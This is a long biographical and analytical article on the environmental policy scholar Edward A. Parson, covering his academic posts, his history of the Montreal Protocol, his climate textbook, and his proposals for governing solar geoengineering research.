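# The career of Edward A. Parson, from physics and environmental policy to UCLA Law and AI governance

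## Who is Edward Parson, and what posts has Parson held?

Edward A. Parson, who goes by Ted, is a scholar of environmental policy and a professor at the law school of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). He first made his reputation with a prize-winning history of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limits and, through later amendments, phases out chemicals that destroy stratospheric ozone. He followed it with a textbook on climate change, then many papers on how governments should handle proposals to deliberately cool the planet. Since 2017 he has also worked on the governance of artificial intelligence. His degrees are in physics, management science and public policy. He has held chairs in law at two American universities, though no official biography lists a law degree.

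### Education

Parson earned a B.Sc. in physics from University College at the University of Toronto in 1975, an M.Sc. in management science from the University of British Columbia in 1981 and a Ph.D. in public policy from Harvard in 1992. The dates come from his official UCLA Law faculty profile, *Edward A. Parson*. Management science uses mathematical models to improve organisations' decisions. Study probably did not fill all seventeen years between his first and last degrees. Parson was once a professional classical musician and an organiser of grass-roots environmental groups. The biographies give no years for either, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Edward Parson* puts both before his academic career.

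Parson's dissertation, *Negotiating Climate Cooperation: Learning from Theory, Simulations, and History*, is dated May 1992 and examines how countries might reach agreement on climate change. A month later, governments met in Rio de Janeiro for the Earth Summit and signed the first UN climate treaty. Parson went on using all three methods in the subtitle. He wrote theory with the Harvard economist Richard Zeckhauser, on environmental bargaining between unequal countries. His 1996 essay *What Can You Learn From a Game?* was about simulations, in which people play the parties to a negotiation or a crisis while researchers watch what they do, and he was still publishing the results of scenario exercises in 2021. His historical work was mostly on the ozone treaty.

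He had been writing on policy at Harvard for some years before his doctorate. In a 1988 discussion paper, he considered whether electricity transmission between the Midwest and the Northeast could partly solve acid rain. That year he and the Canadian policy scholar A. R. Dobell also published an article on a "world atmosphere fund".

### Harvard and Michigan

Parson spent twelve years on the faculty of Harvard's Kennedy School of Government. The official biographies don't give dates for the post. If he started when he finished his doctorate in 1992, he would have left in about 2004. The National Research Council's *Analysis of Global Change Assessments* (2007) lists him as a committee member from the University of Michigan, so he probably changed universities in the early or middle 2000s.

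At Harvard, Parson worked on scientific assessments, a subject that matters for nearly all of his later work. A scientific assessment is an organised expert review of the state of knowledge on a question, in a form that policymakers can use. The best-known examples are the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The experts run no new experiments, but judge what the existing evidence supports, and how firmly. In 1997 Parson and nine co-authors published a Harvard discussion paper subtitled *Why do we get the assessments we do?*, and he published other papers on how to make assessments useful to decision-makers.

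At Michigan, Parson held a chair in law named for Joseph L. Sax, along with professorships in public policy and in natural resources and environment. According to the University of Victoria's *Ted Parson*, he has also spent regular summers and two sabbatical years in Canada at the university's Centre for Global Studies.

*Current Research Projects and Interests*, a page on Parson's own site, describes his work while he held three appointments. His largest project was a book on environmental regulation and technology with Jennie Stephens of Clark University. It started from the problem that a company usually knows better than the government what its technology can do and what a cleaner version would cost, and has reasons not to be frank about either. Parson and Stephens used six historical cases, including car exhaust, ozone-depleting chemicals, chlorine from pulp mills and workers' exposure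 to vinyl chloride, to study how regulators try to reduce this advantage, how companies try to keep it, and when a rule succeeds in forcing an industry to develop something new. The book was in revision at the time, and it is not in UCLA Law's list of his publications. Parson had published a related article with Zeckhauser and the law professor Cary Coglianese in the *Minnesota Law Review* in 2004.

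In another project, Parson studied how far today's decision-makers can bind their successors on problems that outlast any government, and how far they may legitimately do so. Climate policy, for example, needs decades of steady effort, yet each set of officials inherits it from people who knew less and faced different conditions. He began the project with a workshop of about 30 experts in Victoria in August 2008. With two researchers from RAND, the American policy institute, and an economist at Penn State, he also studied what happens when a government creates a market as a policy tool, since new markets can change a society's values and institutions as well as its efficiency.

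The same page includes a project on the international governance of climate engineering, which means deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate. Many writers, including Parson, also call it geoengineering. One form, solar geoengineering, would offset some of the warming by reflecting a little sunlight away from the Earth, but would leave the cause in place. The most likely method, according to UCLA Law's *Parson Publishes Commentary in Leading Scientific Journal on Solar Geoengineering* (2021), is to spray a fine mist of reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The other form, carbon dioxide removal, would address the cause by taking the gas back out of the air.

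### A law chair without a law degree

American law schools mostly hire people with law degrees, so Michigan's appointment of Parson was unusual. By the time UCLA recruited him, he was already a professor of law. The most likely reason for Michigan's choice is his subject matter, which includes legal questions that can be studied with economics and policy analysis, such as how states negotiate a treaty, how an agency gets reliable information from a company it regulates, and whether one legislature can bind the next. Joint appointments probably also helped, because Michigan did not have to treat him only as a lawyer.

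UCLA's reasons for hiring him are easier to see. In Legal Planet's *University of Michigan’s Ted Parson to Join UCLA Law Faculty* (2012), the law school presented him as a leading expert on international environmental law and policy and pointed to his two main books and his service to government bodies. Legal Planet, a blog that the environmental law professors of UCLA and Berkeley run together, carried the news on 1 May 2012, and the appointment took effect on 1 July. He has since taught International Environmental Law and Policy, a course on "Future Law", and Property, a traditional law school subject well outside his speciality.

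In welcoming Parson, the law school's magazine, UCLA Law (2012), wrote that his research had been highly influential in the drafting of the Montreal Protocol. That is hard to believe, because governments adopted the protocol in 1987, five years before his doctorate, and the earliest items in his own bibliography are from 1988. The magazine seems to have mistaken his work on the treaty's history for influence on its drafting.

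### UCLA and the Emmett Institute

When Parson moved to Los Angeles, the job included helping to run the Emmett Center, now the Emmett Institute on Climate Change and the Environment. The law school started it in 2008 with a gift from the property executive Dan A. Emmett and his family, and UCLA Law's *Cara Horowitz* describes it as the first American law school centre for climate law and policy.

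Much of the institute's work is teaching through real cases. Students in its Frank G. Wells Environmental Law Clinic, which dates from 1994, represent nonprofit groups and other clients. Their work has included successfully challenging a permit for coal mining on Native American land in Arizona on behalf of Hopi tribal members, and doing legal analysis to help Los Angeles County phase out oil and gas operations, according to the UCLA Emmett Institute's *Our Work at a Glance*. In a second clinic, students work with California legislators on bills. The faculty and staff write policy reports, comment on proposed regulations and file court briefs. The institute also houses long-running research projects on subjects such as tropical forests, clean energy and environmental law in China.

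The executive director, Cara Horowitz, runs the institute from day to day, while the faculty directors and co-directors help set its strategy and lead its research, teaching and public service. Each also has projects of their own. Parson founded the institute's work on the governance of climate engineering in 2017. He also leads a newer project on methane, a greenhouse gas that escapes from oil and gas wells, landfills and farms, often unnoticed. Satellites and other remote sensors can now detect many of these leaks, which raises the legal question of whether existing rules allow regulators to act on satellite data. According to the UCLA Emmett Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), Parson, Horowitz and the staff attorney Juan Pablo Escudero produced a global survey of methane regulations and took it to the UN climate conference in Baku that year, where Parson spoke on a panel about methane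 data.

His titles at UCLA have changed a few times, and the pages that give them do not all agree. The 2012 magazine lists him as "Professor of Law" and co-faculty director. UCLA Law (2015) lists him as Dan and Rae Emmett Professor of Environmental Law and Faculty Co-Director. He went from co-director to director in 2021. In January of that year Ann Carlson, the institute's founding faculty director and by then his co-director, left for the federal agency that regulates car safety. Legal Planet's *Profs. William Boyd and Alex Wang Join Prof. Ted Parson* (late July 2021) calls Parson "faculty director (formerly faculty co-director)" and welcomes Boyd and Wang as the new co-directors. Carlson returned in 2024, also as Faculty Director, so the institute now has two people with that title.

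As of mid-2026, Parson holds the Dan and Rae Emmett chair in environmental law and is a Faculty Director, not a co-director, at the institute, according to the faculty list on UCLA Law's *Environmental Law*. The biography on Legal Planet's *Ted Parson* puts "Distinguished" before the chair's name. This may well be a real honour that the law school has not added to its own pages, but the law school's version is safer to use.

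### Advisory work

Parson has moved between universities and government for most of his career. The biographies list work for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the UN Environment Programme and Canada's Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, but they don't describe what he did there.

Parson wrote at least two studies for the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technical questions until Congress closed it in 1995. The office used a shortened version of one, a paper on transport and global warming, as the transport chapter of *Changing by Degrees*, its 1991 report on climate change. The other was a 1994 background study, *Climate Treaties and Models*. In 1996 he wrote a report for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research institute near Vienna, on the test run of a "policy exercise" on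 climate change, a simulation of the kind he had used in his dissertation.

Parson was a member of the National Assessment Synthesis Team, the federal advisory committee that wrote the first full US National Assessment. A 1990 law requires the American government to report periodically on global change and its effects on the country. The team's report went to the President and Congress in November 2000 (US Global Change Research Program, *Climate Change Impacts on the United States*, 2000). Parson co-wrote the chapters on the Pacific Northwest and Alaska, and another on the social and economic conditions that determine how much harm a given change in climate does. In 2007 he was an author of a government report on scenarios, the descriptions of possible futures that analysts use when they can't make a reliable forecast.

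Parson later sat, as a member from Michigan, on a National Academies committee that reviewed past assessments. The federal climate research programme, which coordinated work at 13 agencies, had asked the Academies, the private bodies that advise the US government on science, what it could learn from earlier assessments before it started another round. The committee mixed academics with people from business, including DuPont's fluorochemicals company and an insurer. It compared eight assessments and, according to the National Research Council's summary, identified 11 essential elements of an effective one. Those that worked commonly had strong leadership, a clear account of how the scientists and policymakers dealt with each other, wide involvement of the people affected and a plan for communicating the results. The committee also wanted future assessments to offer tools for regional and local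 decisions. Parson had already written parts of a large assessment and studied why some assessments have influence.

Outside government, he joined the national advisory board of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, in 2005. In 2017 he published a policy brief on using a world commission to start the discussion of climate engineering. Such a commission now exists, the World Commission on Climate Overshoot, named for the prospect of warming past the agreed limits. UCLA Law, his employer, credits his work with helping to create it and lists him as one of the commission's senior advisers.

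## What do the books on ozone and climate argue?

Parson made his name with *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), a history of how governments dealt with ozone depletion from the 1960s to the 1990s. For about ten years they failed to agree on any international limits. Then they adopted the Montreal Protocol, and use of ozone-depleting chemicals fell further and faster than even the boldest forecasters had expected. Parson gives expert assessment much of the credit for both the agreement and the speed of the decline, and he has tried to apply the lesson to climate change.

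### How the chemicals destroy ozone, and what the treaty requires

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are man-made chemicals that don't burn and are not very toxic, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. They are also very stable. As Ravishankara, Newman and colleagues explain, CFCs survive in the lower atmosphere and eventually reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet radiation reaches the ground, where it can cause skin cancer. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the hypothesis that CFCs destroy ozone in this way.

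The original Montreal Protocol required a 50 percent cut in CFC use. Gallagher (1992), in *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law*, reviews the treaty's rules on trade with countries outside it and its concessions for developing countries. Article 6 is the important provision for Parson's argument. It requires member countries to reassess the controls at least every four years from 1990, with advice from panels of experts, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Benedick (2005), the former chief American negotiator, told the US Senate that the list of controlled chemicals had grown from 8 to more than 90.

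### Ten years of deadlock

The first controls were national. In 1977 the United States banned most CFC spray cans, and Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, notes that shoppers accepted the ban and switched to roll-on deodorants and pump sprays. International action was much slower. The UN had a World Plan of Action by 1977, but the first specific proposal to control CFCs by treaty came only in 1983, according to the chronology in Andersen and Sarma's UN history, also called *Protecting the Ozone Layer*. Two years later, governments signed the Vienna Convention, a framework agreement that required no cuts.

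One reason for the delay was that the scientific evidence was incomplete. In 1981 an international assessment estimated that CFCs might destroy up to about 15 percent of the ozone layer by the middle of the 21st century if emissions continued. This was a model projection, and nobody had yet shown that ozone was declining worldwide. Parson (1997) pointed out in *International Environmental Negotiations* that establishing this decline took ten years.

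Governments also didn't know how far they could cut CFC use. Parson's 2002 article *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes two serious attempts to find out, both from 1979. The RAND Corporation concluded that the United States could reduce its use by at most 25 percent, whatever it was willing to pay. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences put the limit at 50 percent. Both groups had surveyed and interviewed people in industry, and the Academy's committee included a few industry experts. The experts' opinions varied widely, yet both reports supported the companies' position that cuts would be difficult, costly and dangerous. People who wanted deeper cuts could not show otherwise because the companies held most of the technical knowledge they needed. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, spent about $70 million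 on substitutes in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner (2005) in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*.

The estimates were badly wrong, and Parson thinks this kind of error is normal. A company's best engineers are valuable, and it has little reason to lend them to a government that wants to restrict its products. If it does take part, its advice is usually either too vague to use or a defence of what it already does.

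### What assessment added to the science

Parson explains the 1987 agreement by distinguishing scientific findings from assessments of them. He argues that authoritative assessments gave scientific claims a power to change what governments and companies did, which the claims lacked on their own, even when they were well known and scientists had verified them.

An assessment can affect negotiations even though it contains no new results. A negotiator who faces an unwelcome paper on ozone loss can usually cite another paper, or a respectable scientist who disagrees. A joint statement by most of the leading people in the field is much harder to dismiss, and a government that tries will look as if it is stalling. The assessment doesn't prescribe a policy on CFCs, but it removes some arguments from the negotiation, and the parties then have to bargain over what is still in dispute.

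The timing fits this argument. The first comprehensive international assessment dates from 1985, and the World Meteorological Organization published it in 1986. That same year, DuPont broke with the other producers and supported an international cap on the growth of CFC emissions. Governments adopted the protocol in September 1987.

Parson was not claiming that science drove the negotiations. The political scientist Karen Litfin had argued against that view in *Ozone Discourses*, which he reviewed in the 1997 essay. Litfin had found that the science was contested and could support more than one policy, and that technically trained officials chose which interpretation to put before the negotiators. In 1986, for example, these officials began to emphasize what would happen if CFC production kept growing for decades. Litfin also thought the Antarctic ozone hole mattered more than the negotiators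 admitted, because it made the alarming interpretations easier to accept. The negotiators said they were leaving it aside because nobody had yet reliably tied it to CFCs.

Parson considered this a real contribution and praised its detailed evidence. But he objected that Litfin offered no specific alternative explanation, and that focusing on "discourses" made the people and organisations doing the negotiating less central. His own book makes them central again, and its explanation depends on who wrote the assessments and who had to respond to them. Its appendices list the interviews and archives it draws on.

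### Why the treaty kept getting stricter

The 50 percent cut agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol would not have saved the ozone layer. Most of the protocol's success came from what happened afterward, and the book's account of that later period is its more original half.

Parson's chapter *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* (2003) begins with two disturbing claims scientists had made in 1985, that ozone over Antarctica was collapsing every spring and that ozone was also falling heavily worldwide. British measurements at Halley Bay had shown Antarctic levels about half those of the 1960s, according to *A Hole in the Sky*. The chapter follows the three years of research into both claims, which reached an initial resolution only in the year after the protocol. By then the new treaty was already out of date, and calls to eliminate CFCs altogether spread quickly.

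Governments now wanted to know whether industry could manage without CFCs, the question on which the 1979 studies had failed. The protocol provided for expert panels on science, environmental effects, technology and economics. The organisers set them up hastily in late 1988, with little political oversight, and Parson believes this freedom helped a great deal. His 2002 article gives the fullest short account of the technology panel, which merged with the economics panel in 1990.

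The panel's organisers decided early that most of the expertise they needed was in private companies. They set up a separate group for each main use of CFCs, such as refrigerants, solvents or foams, and filled the groups mainly with people from firms that used the chemicals. They kept CFC producers out of the first assessment because negotiators did not trust companies that had obstructed controls for so long, but let them in from 1990.

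Companies sent good people because they needed help. The protocol had just required them to halve their CFC use, and in the United States they had already stopped using CFCs in spray cans, the one large use that was easy to replace. Even the biggest firms couldn't match one of these groups' expertise on, say, solvents, and the groups had antitrust protection, so competitors could work together legally. Members also picked up commercially useful information about where the market was going. The work carried some prestige for the engineers too, since many of the best people in their fields worked for rival firms and they rarely got to work with them.

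The groups kept finding ways to use less CFC than the treaty allowed. They reported what was feasible, and governments tightened the limits, though not always to the level in the reports. Stricter limits, or the expectation of them, then gave companies more reason to look for substitutes and to keep sending experts to the groups. Some of the experts went back to their industries and urged other firms to switch. Companies cut their use ahead of the legal requirements so consistently that, Parson writes, the regulations looked almost superfluous. Worldwide use of the chemicals fell by about 95 percent in either ten or fifteen years (he has used both figures).

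There was an obvious danger that companies would use the panel to promote their own products. The main safeguard was to choose members who knew the same technology but had different interests in it. If a firm exaggerated the merits of its substitute, people from competing firms could recognize the exaggeration and had every reason to object. Makers of substitutes generally wanted a fast transition, while users, who would pay for it, did not want it to go too fast. The safeguard didn't always work. When members believed they could block further controls, they put in little effort and the reports were weak. Members also stopped sharing what they knew when a judgement was likely to make or ruin particular firms.

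Some of the substitutes also caused problems. Producers first turned to close chemical relatives of CFCs called HCFCs, which do less damage to ozone but still some, and to HFCs, which contain no chlorine. In 1988 the industry did not expect commercial quantities of the main HFC before 1993, Falkner reports; a year later, DuPont promised them by the end of 1990. But many HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the member countries added them to the protocol, according to AAAS's *The Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion and Its Impacts on Environmental Policy*.

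Parson calls an arrangement of this kind adaptive. *The Montreal Protocol* (Parson, 1998) defines an adaptive regime as one that is based on recognising that nobody can fully know at the outset what reaching the goal will take, and that has a way to bring new knowledge into the rules. He said in a 2001 talk, summarised in Environment Canada's *Adaptive Management* (2001), that this takes a capacity to learn and a capacity to respond. Learning needs steady spending on research and monitoring, and the patience to wait for results. To respond, officials have to admit they were wrong and change rules that people have come to rely on.

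### Reception and rival explanations

The book won the International Studies Association's Harold and Margaret Sprout Award in 2004. The association gives the award each year to the best book on environmental politics, giving weight to theory, rigour and accessibility, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Political science's Jessica Green honored for book on environmental politics*. Molina, who by then had won a Nobel Prize for the ozone work, called the book's treatment authoritative in an endorsement for the publisher.

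Other scholars explain the treaty differently. Grundmann starts with the American spray-can ban, after which US producers complained that their European competitors had an unfair advantage. A treaty would put everyone under the same rules, which may be why American producers no longer opposed one from 1986 on, while the Europeans kept resisting and citing scientific uncertainty. Grundmann adds that substitutes were becoming available at low cost, and doubts that agreement among scientists explains much. The report that established the worldwide decline in ozone came out in 1988, a year after the protocol, and contained no consensus on the cause.

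The point about the 1988 report barely weakens Parson's account of the negotiations, which relies on earlier assessments. The split between American and European producers is a bigger problem. They drew opposite conclusions from the same assessment, so commercial interest must at least partly explain who moved first.

Parson has a good answer to the charge that ozone was simply an easy problem. It did not look easy in 1979, when the two best studies found that deep cuts were impossible at any price, and governments stayed deadlocked for years afterwards. Even if cheap substitutes were within reach all along, governments lacked reliable information about them until the technology panel supplied it.

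Falkner agrees that technology was decisive but gives the companies more of the credit. Governments never seriously considered developing substitutes themselves, so what negotiators thought possible depended largely on the producers' investment decisions. DuPont alone committed more than $75 million to the search in 1988 and 1989. Falkner also points out that, under the same treaty, some user industries moved early while many others waited for the producers to solve the problem, and finds little in the treaty's design to explain the difference. Parson would probably reply that the threat of regulation came first. He writes that the threat got most companies to join the panel and still mattered ten years later. The two accounts are mostly compatible and differ mainly on whether the rules or the companies determined the pace of change.

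The Foreign Service Journal (2010) stresses American leadership, noting that US negotiators arrived with a well-prepared strategy and support in Congress. But it, too, describes the treaty's ability to adapt to new information as perhaps its greatest strength.

Epstein, Pérez and colleagues (2014), in *Governing the invisible commons*, list Parson's argument among several that rely on one or a few causes. They coded the case before and after 1989, using a database with about 200 possible variables, and concluded that the success may have come from many conditions acting together, including the small number of major producers. They caution that a single case can prove little. The same caution applies to Parson's argument, since there was only one ozone treaty and nobody can rerun it without the panels. His best evidence is the comparison between the studies that failed in 1979 and the panel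 that succeeded ten years later. But the method was not the only difference, because by 1989 the companies were also facing a binding treaty.

### The climate textbook and *A Subtle Balance*

Parson wrote *The Science and Politics of Global Climate Change: A Guide to the Debate*, an introduction for students and general readers, with the atmospheric scientist Andrew Dessler. It came out in 2006, and the latest edition UCLA Law lists is the third, from 2019.

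Dessler and Parson separate disagreements about facts, such as whether human activity is warming the planet, from disagreements about values, such as how much people today should give up for the sake of people in 2100. Evidence can settle only the first kind. The two get mixed up in public argument, often because someone who dislikes a policy finds it easier to attack the science than to defend an unpopular preference. They argue that governments should not wait for certainty before they act. The policy chapters probably needed the most rewriting between editions, because the main international agreement in 2006 was the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding targets for rich countries, while under the Paris Agreement of 2015 each country sets its own.

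*A Subtle Balance* (2015), edited by Parson, is a collection on evidence, expertise and democracy in public policy between 1970 and 2010. The title refers to the problem that elected governments need experts but can't hand decisions over to them. Parson knew this problem from the ozone case, where the technology panel handled it fairly well by telling governments what cuts were feasible and taking care not to tell them which to adopt.

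### What carries over from ozone to climate

Parson does not think governments can copy the Montreal Protocol for climate change. They could ban CFCs because the chemicals were a small part of the economy, whereas greenhouse gases come from energy, transport, farming and much else. In the 2002 article, he wrote that the approach of cutting the harmful activity to zero is "deeply suspect, if not impossible" for climate.

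Parson does want to carry the technology panel over from ozone to climate. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) was assessing ways to cut emissions with the same procedures it used for atmospheric science. Large teams, mostly from universities, research institutes and governments, wrote chapters on broad themes, and government delegates then negotiated the summaries line by line. Very few industry experts took part. Parson found the results too general to help anyone reduce emissions. The question of how to cut them was important because, by his account, plausible assumptions put global emissions in 2100 anywhere from half to ten times the current level. If cuts turned out to be cheap, governments could agree on them without first settling every dispute about the climate.

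Parson proposed breaking the problem into pieces small enough for a panel of engineers to handle. His candidates included energy use in steel and paper making, the fuel efficiency of cars, household appliances, and capturing carbon from fossil fuels. He left out gas turbines and solar cells because a better design there can give one company a decisive lead, so its experts would keep quiet. The panels would have to work outside the IPCC, with enough official standing for governments to listen and for competitors to cooperate legally.

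Parson recognised that motivation is the weak point. Companies joined the ozone panel because a treaty had already ordered them to cut, and in 2002 it still cost nothing to emit carbon dioxide in most of the industrialised world. He thought a price of a few dollars a ton, or even a credible threat of regulation, might start the same cycle in some industries. The cycle could begin in the countries that carried out the Kyoto Protocol and spread to the United States through multinational companies.

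Grundmann is sceptical of any such borrowing. He calls ozone a "tame" problem, with a clear solution and test of success, and climate change a "wicked" one that governments can manage but never solve. This objection only partly applies to Parson's plan, because he was looking for tame problems within the larger one. But solving them would also have to make enough difference to the larger problem. Grundmann notes that some European countries had been making cars and buildings more efficient since the oil crisis of the 1970s, and that this was not enough to keep long-run warming below two degrees.

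## How did Parson come to work on AI?

Parson's first funded project on artificial intelligence began with a grant in May 2017. Two months earlier, the same funder had paid for his research on climate engineering, a subject he had published on since at least 2010. In 2016 he had published a short theoretical article on why societies control some technological risks well and others badly, and included AI among the hard cases.

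### Why climate engineering needs governing

Cutting emissions is slow and expensive, and every country wants the others to do more. Solar geoengineering might be fast and cheap. In a 2017 funding proposal, *Governance of Climate Engineering*, Parson wrote that some methods appear able to cool the Earth within about a year, for billions of dollars a year, though they can't solve the whole problem. A single large country could afford that, and it would affect everyone else.

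Governments have no agreed way to decide who may start such a programme or how much cooling is right. Its effects might differ by region and season, and scientists might not be able to tell which changes it had caused. A country could then blame a drought on another country's spraying, and nobody could settle the dispute. Politicians who expect a cheap way to cool the planet might also try less hard to cut emissions.

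### The 2013 proposal

Parson wrote his best-known proposal, which concerns research, for the journal *Science* with David Keith of Harvard, who was planning a stratospheric experiment. *End the Deadlock on Governance of Geoengineering Research* (Parson and Keith, 2013) described a stuck debate. Some campaigners and a few scientists wanted strict controls on all field experiments, or even on all research, while many other scientists more quietly wanted no new controls.

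Meanwhile there were almost no international rules. In 2012 a project funded by a Haida village in British Columbia spread 100 metric tons of iron-rich dust over 10,000 square kilometres of ocean in an attempt to restore salmon stocks and earn carbon credits. The Canadian authorities apparently didn't know about it, and the project broke no international law.

Parson and Keith proposed two thresholds. For solar geoengineering, they suggested measuring an experiment by how much it changes the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre, averaged over the whole planet and a year. Full use would reflect roughly 1 percent of sunlight and change the balance by a few watts. Above about one hundredth of a watt, the level at which the climate's response would be barely detectable, there would be a moratorium, with scientists promising not to carry out experiments and governments promising not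 to fund or allow them. Below about one millionth of a watt, research could go ahead. The proposal did not cover experiments between the thresholds, because Parson and Keith expected few scientists to want to do them.

New rules would still require researchers running small experiments to announce their plans in a public registry, publish their results in full and follow the same best-practice environmental standards wherever they worked. Governments would enforce these rules because a privately funded project, like the Haida one, can avoid peer review. Funding agencies and regulators could start by coordinating informally, without a treaty.

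The moratorium was meant to reassure people that small experiments would not slide into planetary-scale use. In return, research could continue. Parson and Keith argued that if governments blocked research and later faced a climate emergency, they would have only untested and dangerous methods to choose from.

### The objection to research, and Parson's replies

Clive Hamilton, an Australian professor of public ethics, objected in *Geoengineering* (2013) that the plan measured the wrong risks. Even if every experiment were physically harmless, a handful could create a group of scientists, companies and politicians with an interest in continuing the research. This group might play down the dangers, and political leaders might treat the research as an excuse to delay emissions cuts. Hamilton concluded that governance should come before research.

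Hamilton was unfair to describe the plan as leaving small experiments to self-regulation, since Parson and Keith had called self-regulation insufficient. But his main point is good, because a limit in watts doesn't measure a lobby's growth. The moratorium only partly addresses this concern, because a strong enough lobby could press governments to lift it.

Parson takes seriously the worry that solar geoengineering would weaken support for emissions cuts, but thinks the evidence for it is weak. In *The Politics of Geoengineering Are Getting Stranger* (Legal Planet, April 2025), he wrote that learning about solar geoengineering is at least as likely to strengthen people's support for emissions cuts as to weaken it. He guessed that support grows because the idea alarms people. He conceded that the studies behind this finding are of individuals, so they are a poor guide to what organised interests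 would do.

Parson replies more broadly that some opponents argue in a way that no evidence could answer. In the 2021 *Science* editorial *Geoengineering: Symmetric Precaution*, he called their concerns valid but complained that they treated the rejection of research as an axiom. In Legal Planet's *Arguments over solar geoengineering research* (2021), he noted that the dispute about research rests on a deeper one about whether using the technology could ever be acceptable. There is little evidence to settle that dispute because nobody has used the technology.

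Other opponents make a more political case. Biermann, Oomen and colleagues (2022), in *Solar Geoengineering*, argued that the present international system cannot govern planetary cooling justly and inclusively. They called for an international non-use agreement under which governments would renounce large-scale use, refuse to fund research and ban outdoor experiments. According to the University of Waterloo's abstract of *Toward an evidence-informed, responsible, and inclusive debate on solar geoengineering* (2024), Parson and his co-authors replied that this would deprive future policymakers of knowledge they might need to protect people and ecosystems. They wanted governments to assess the technology's risks alongside those of climate change, and to bring more countries into the discussion.

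That reply does not show that just governance is possible. If Biermann and colleagues are right that it is impossible, more research could make a bad decision more tempting. But a non-use agreement would bind only the countries that joined, and the rest of the world would then know less about what a country outside the agreement was doing.

### The Climate Overshoot Commission

Parson's 2017 idea of a world commission took five years to carry out. He sat on a steering committee, mediated by UCLA fellow Adrien Abécassis, that considered how to start a public debate. The committee recommended a commission, and the Global Commission on Governing Risks from Climate Overshoot began work in 2022 under Pascal Lamy, former head of the World Trade Organization. It had 16 members at launch and 12 when it reported. Parson was senior adviser, not a member. Jesse Reynolds, another former UCLA fellow,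 ran the secretariat, according to UCLA Newsroom's *UCLA research informs new global commission on governing climate risks*.

The commission published its report in September 2023. In Legal Planet's *The Climate Overshoot Commission Releases its Report*, Parson praised the report's warning that the world would probably pass 1.5°C of warming, but noted that the report did not address the risk of passing 2°C.

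The Climate Overshoot Commission's *Reducing the Risks of Climate Overshoot* (2023) called for a moratorium on solar geoengineering and more research into it, much as Parson and Keith had done ten years earlier. But the commission defined its moratorium differently, to cover anything that risked significant harm across borders, whatever its purpose, so that nobody could avoid it by calling a huge intervention an experiment. In Legal Planet's *The Overshoot Commission Addresses Geoengineering* (2023), Parson traced this test to the Trail Smelter arbitration of 1941, an early source of the rule that states must not cause environmental harm abroad. He noted that every experiment anyone was then considering fell far below the threshold.

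The commission also wanted to keep for-profit companies from leading research and fossil fuel interests from funding it, and it wanted an independent scientific review every few years. These rules answer Hamilton better than the 2013 plan did, because they are meant to stop a lobby from forming. Climate Analytics' *Overshoot Commission’s veneer of neutrality is solar radiation modification PR by stealth* (2023) argued that the support for research undercut the moratorium. Parson thought the commission had handled the subject very well, though he was not a neutral judge, having helped create it.

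### Parson's position in 2025 and 2026

Parson still supports research on solar geoengineering and does not advocate its use. In the April 2025 post he called it a stopgap that could allow more time for cutting emissions and removing carbon dioxide. He estimated that between two and a dozen major players could probably do it after about ten years of development, but nobody was doing it yet. He thought the biggest problems were political, social and legal.

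He also wrote that the side effects were well understood, and small compared with the climate harm avoided. The climate scientist Alan Robock (2025), in *The Politics of Geoengineering Are Getting Stranger*, agreed with the rest of the post but replied that researchers were still trying to measure those risks. Robock is probably right, since the commission Parson advised had found that the world did not yet know enough to make informed decisions, and much of Parson's own case for research depends on how much remains unknown.

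The post was mainly about bills in American state legislatures to ban solar geoengineering. Legislators in more than 30 states had introduced them, though only Tennessee had enacted one. Parson connected the bills to the conspiracy theory that aircraft are secretly spraying chemicals. He thought the bans would do little direct harm, because anyone who wanted to cool the planet could do it from somewhere else.

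His UCLA project, now called the Earth System Interventions Law and Policy Project, also covers proposals to stabilise glaciers. In 2026 it held three meetings in Latin America for more than 90 policymakers from 19 countries, according to the Emmett Institute's *Earth System Interventions Law and Policy Project*. Parson addressed the Parliament of Latin America and the Caribbean at one of them, as Legal Planet's *Legislating Sunlight Reflection in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2026) describes. Opposition to solar geoengineering remains strong. The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Precaution Means Non-Use* reports that more than 600 academics support its proposal, and welcomes a May 2026 UN Environment Programme working paper that found the technology was not "a viable climate response".

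### The knowledge-control dilemma

One of Hamilton's points in reply to the 2013 plan was that society can influence a technology more easily before people depend on it. This is half of a dilemma that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. Early on, nobody knows enough about a technology's harms to choose the right controls. By the time the harms are clear, many people have an interest in keeping the technology as it is, which makes it hard to control.

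Parson took up this knowledge-control dilemma in *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016), an article in the *UCLA Law Review*. He also drew on a study of fisheries by Donald Ludwig and colleagues, which found a similar problem with a different cause. When nobody is sure how many fish a fleet can safely catch, political pressure moves officials towards optimistic estimates, and the fleet catches too many.

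Taken literally, the dilemma means that no society can control technological risks. Parson rejected this extreme version because industrial democracies have controlled many such risks fairly well. He thought the tension was real but much stronger for some risks than for others. To see why, he considered separately how well people understand the way a risk causes harm and how able governments are to act on it.

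### Risks that societies have managed well

Many new technologies do harm in familiar ways. A new model of car still burns fuel, and scientists know what its exhaust does to the air. As Parson put it, "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements". Governments usually act late, after millions of dirty cars are on the road. But as traffic grows and cleaner engines improve, supporters of regulation win the argument more easily. Parson counts this as success only if the environment can withstand the delay.

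Nuclear power is Parson's main example of a system with precaution built in. Serious accidents are rare and have complicated causes, so engineers cannot fully predict them, but they can add several layers of backup. There are relatively few plants, competent organisations run them, and hardly anyone objects to strict safety rules in principle.

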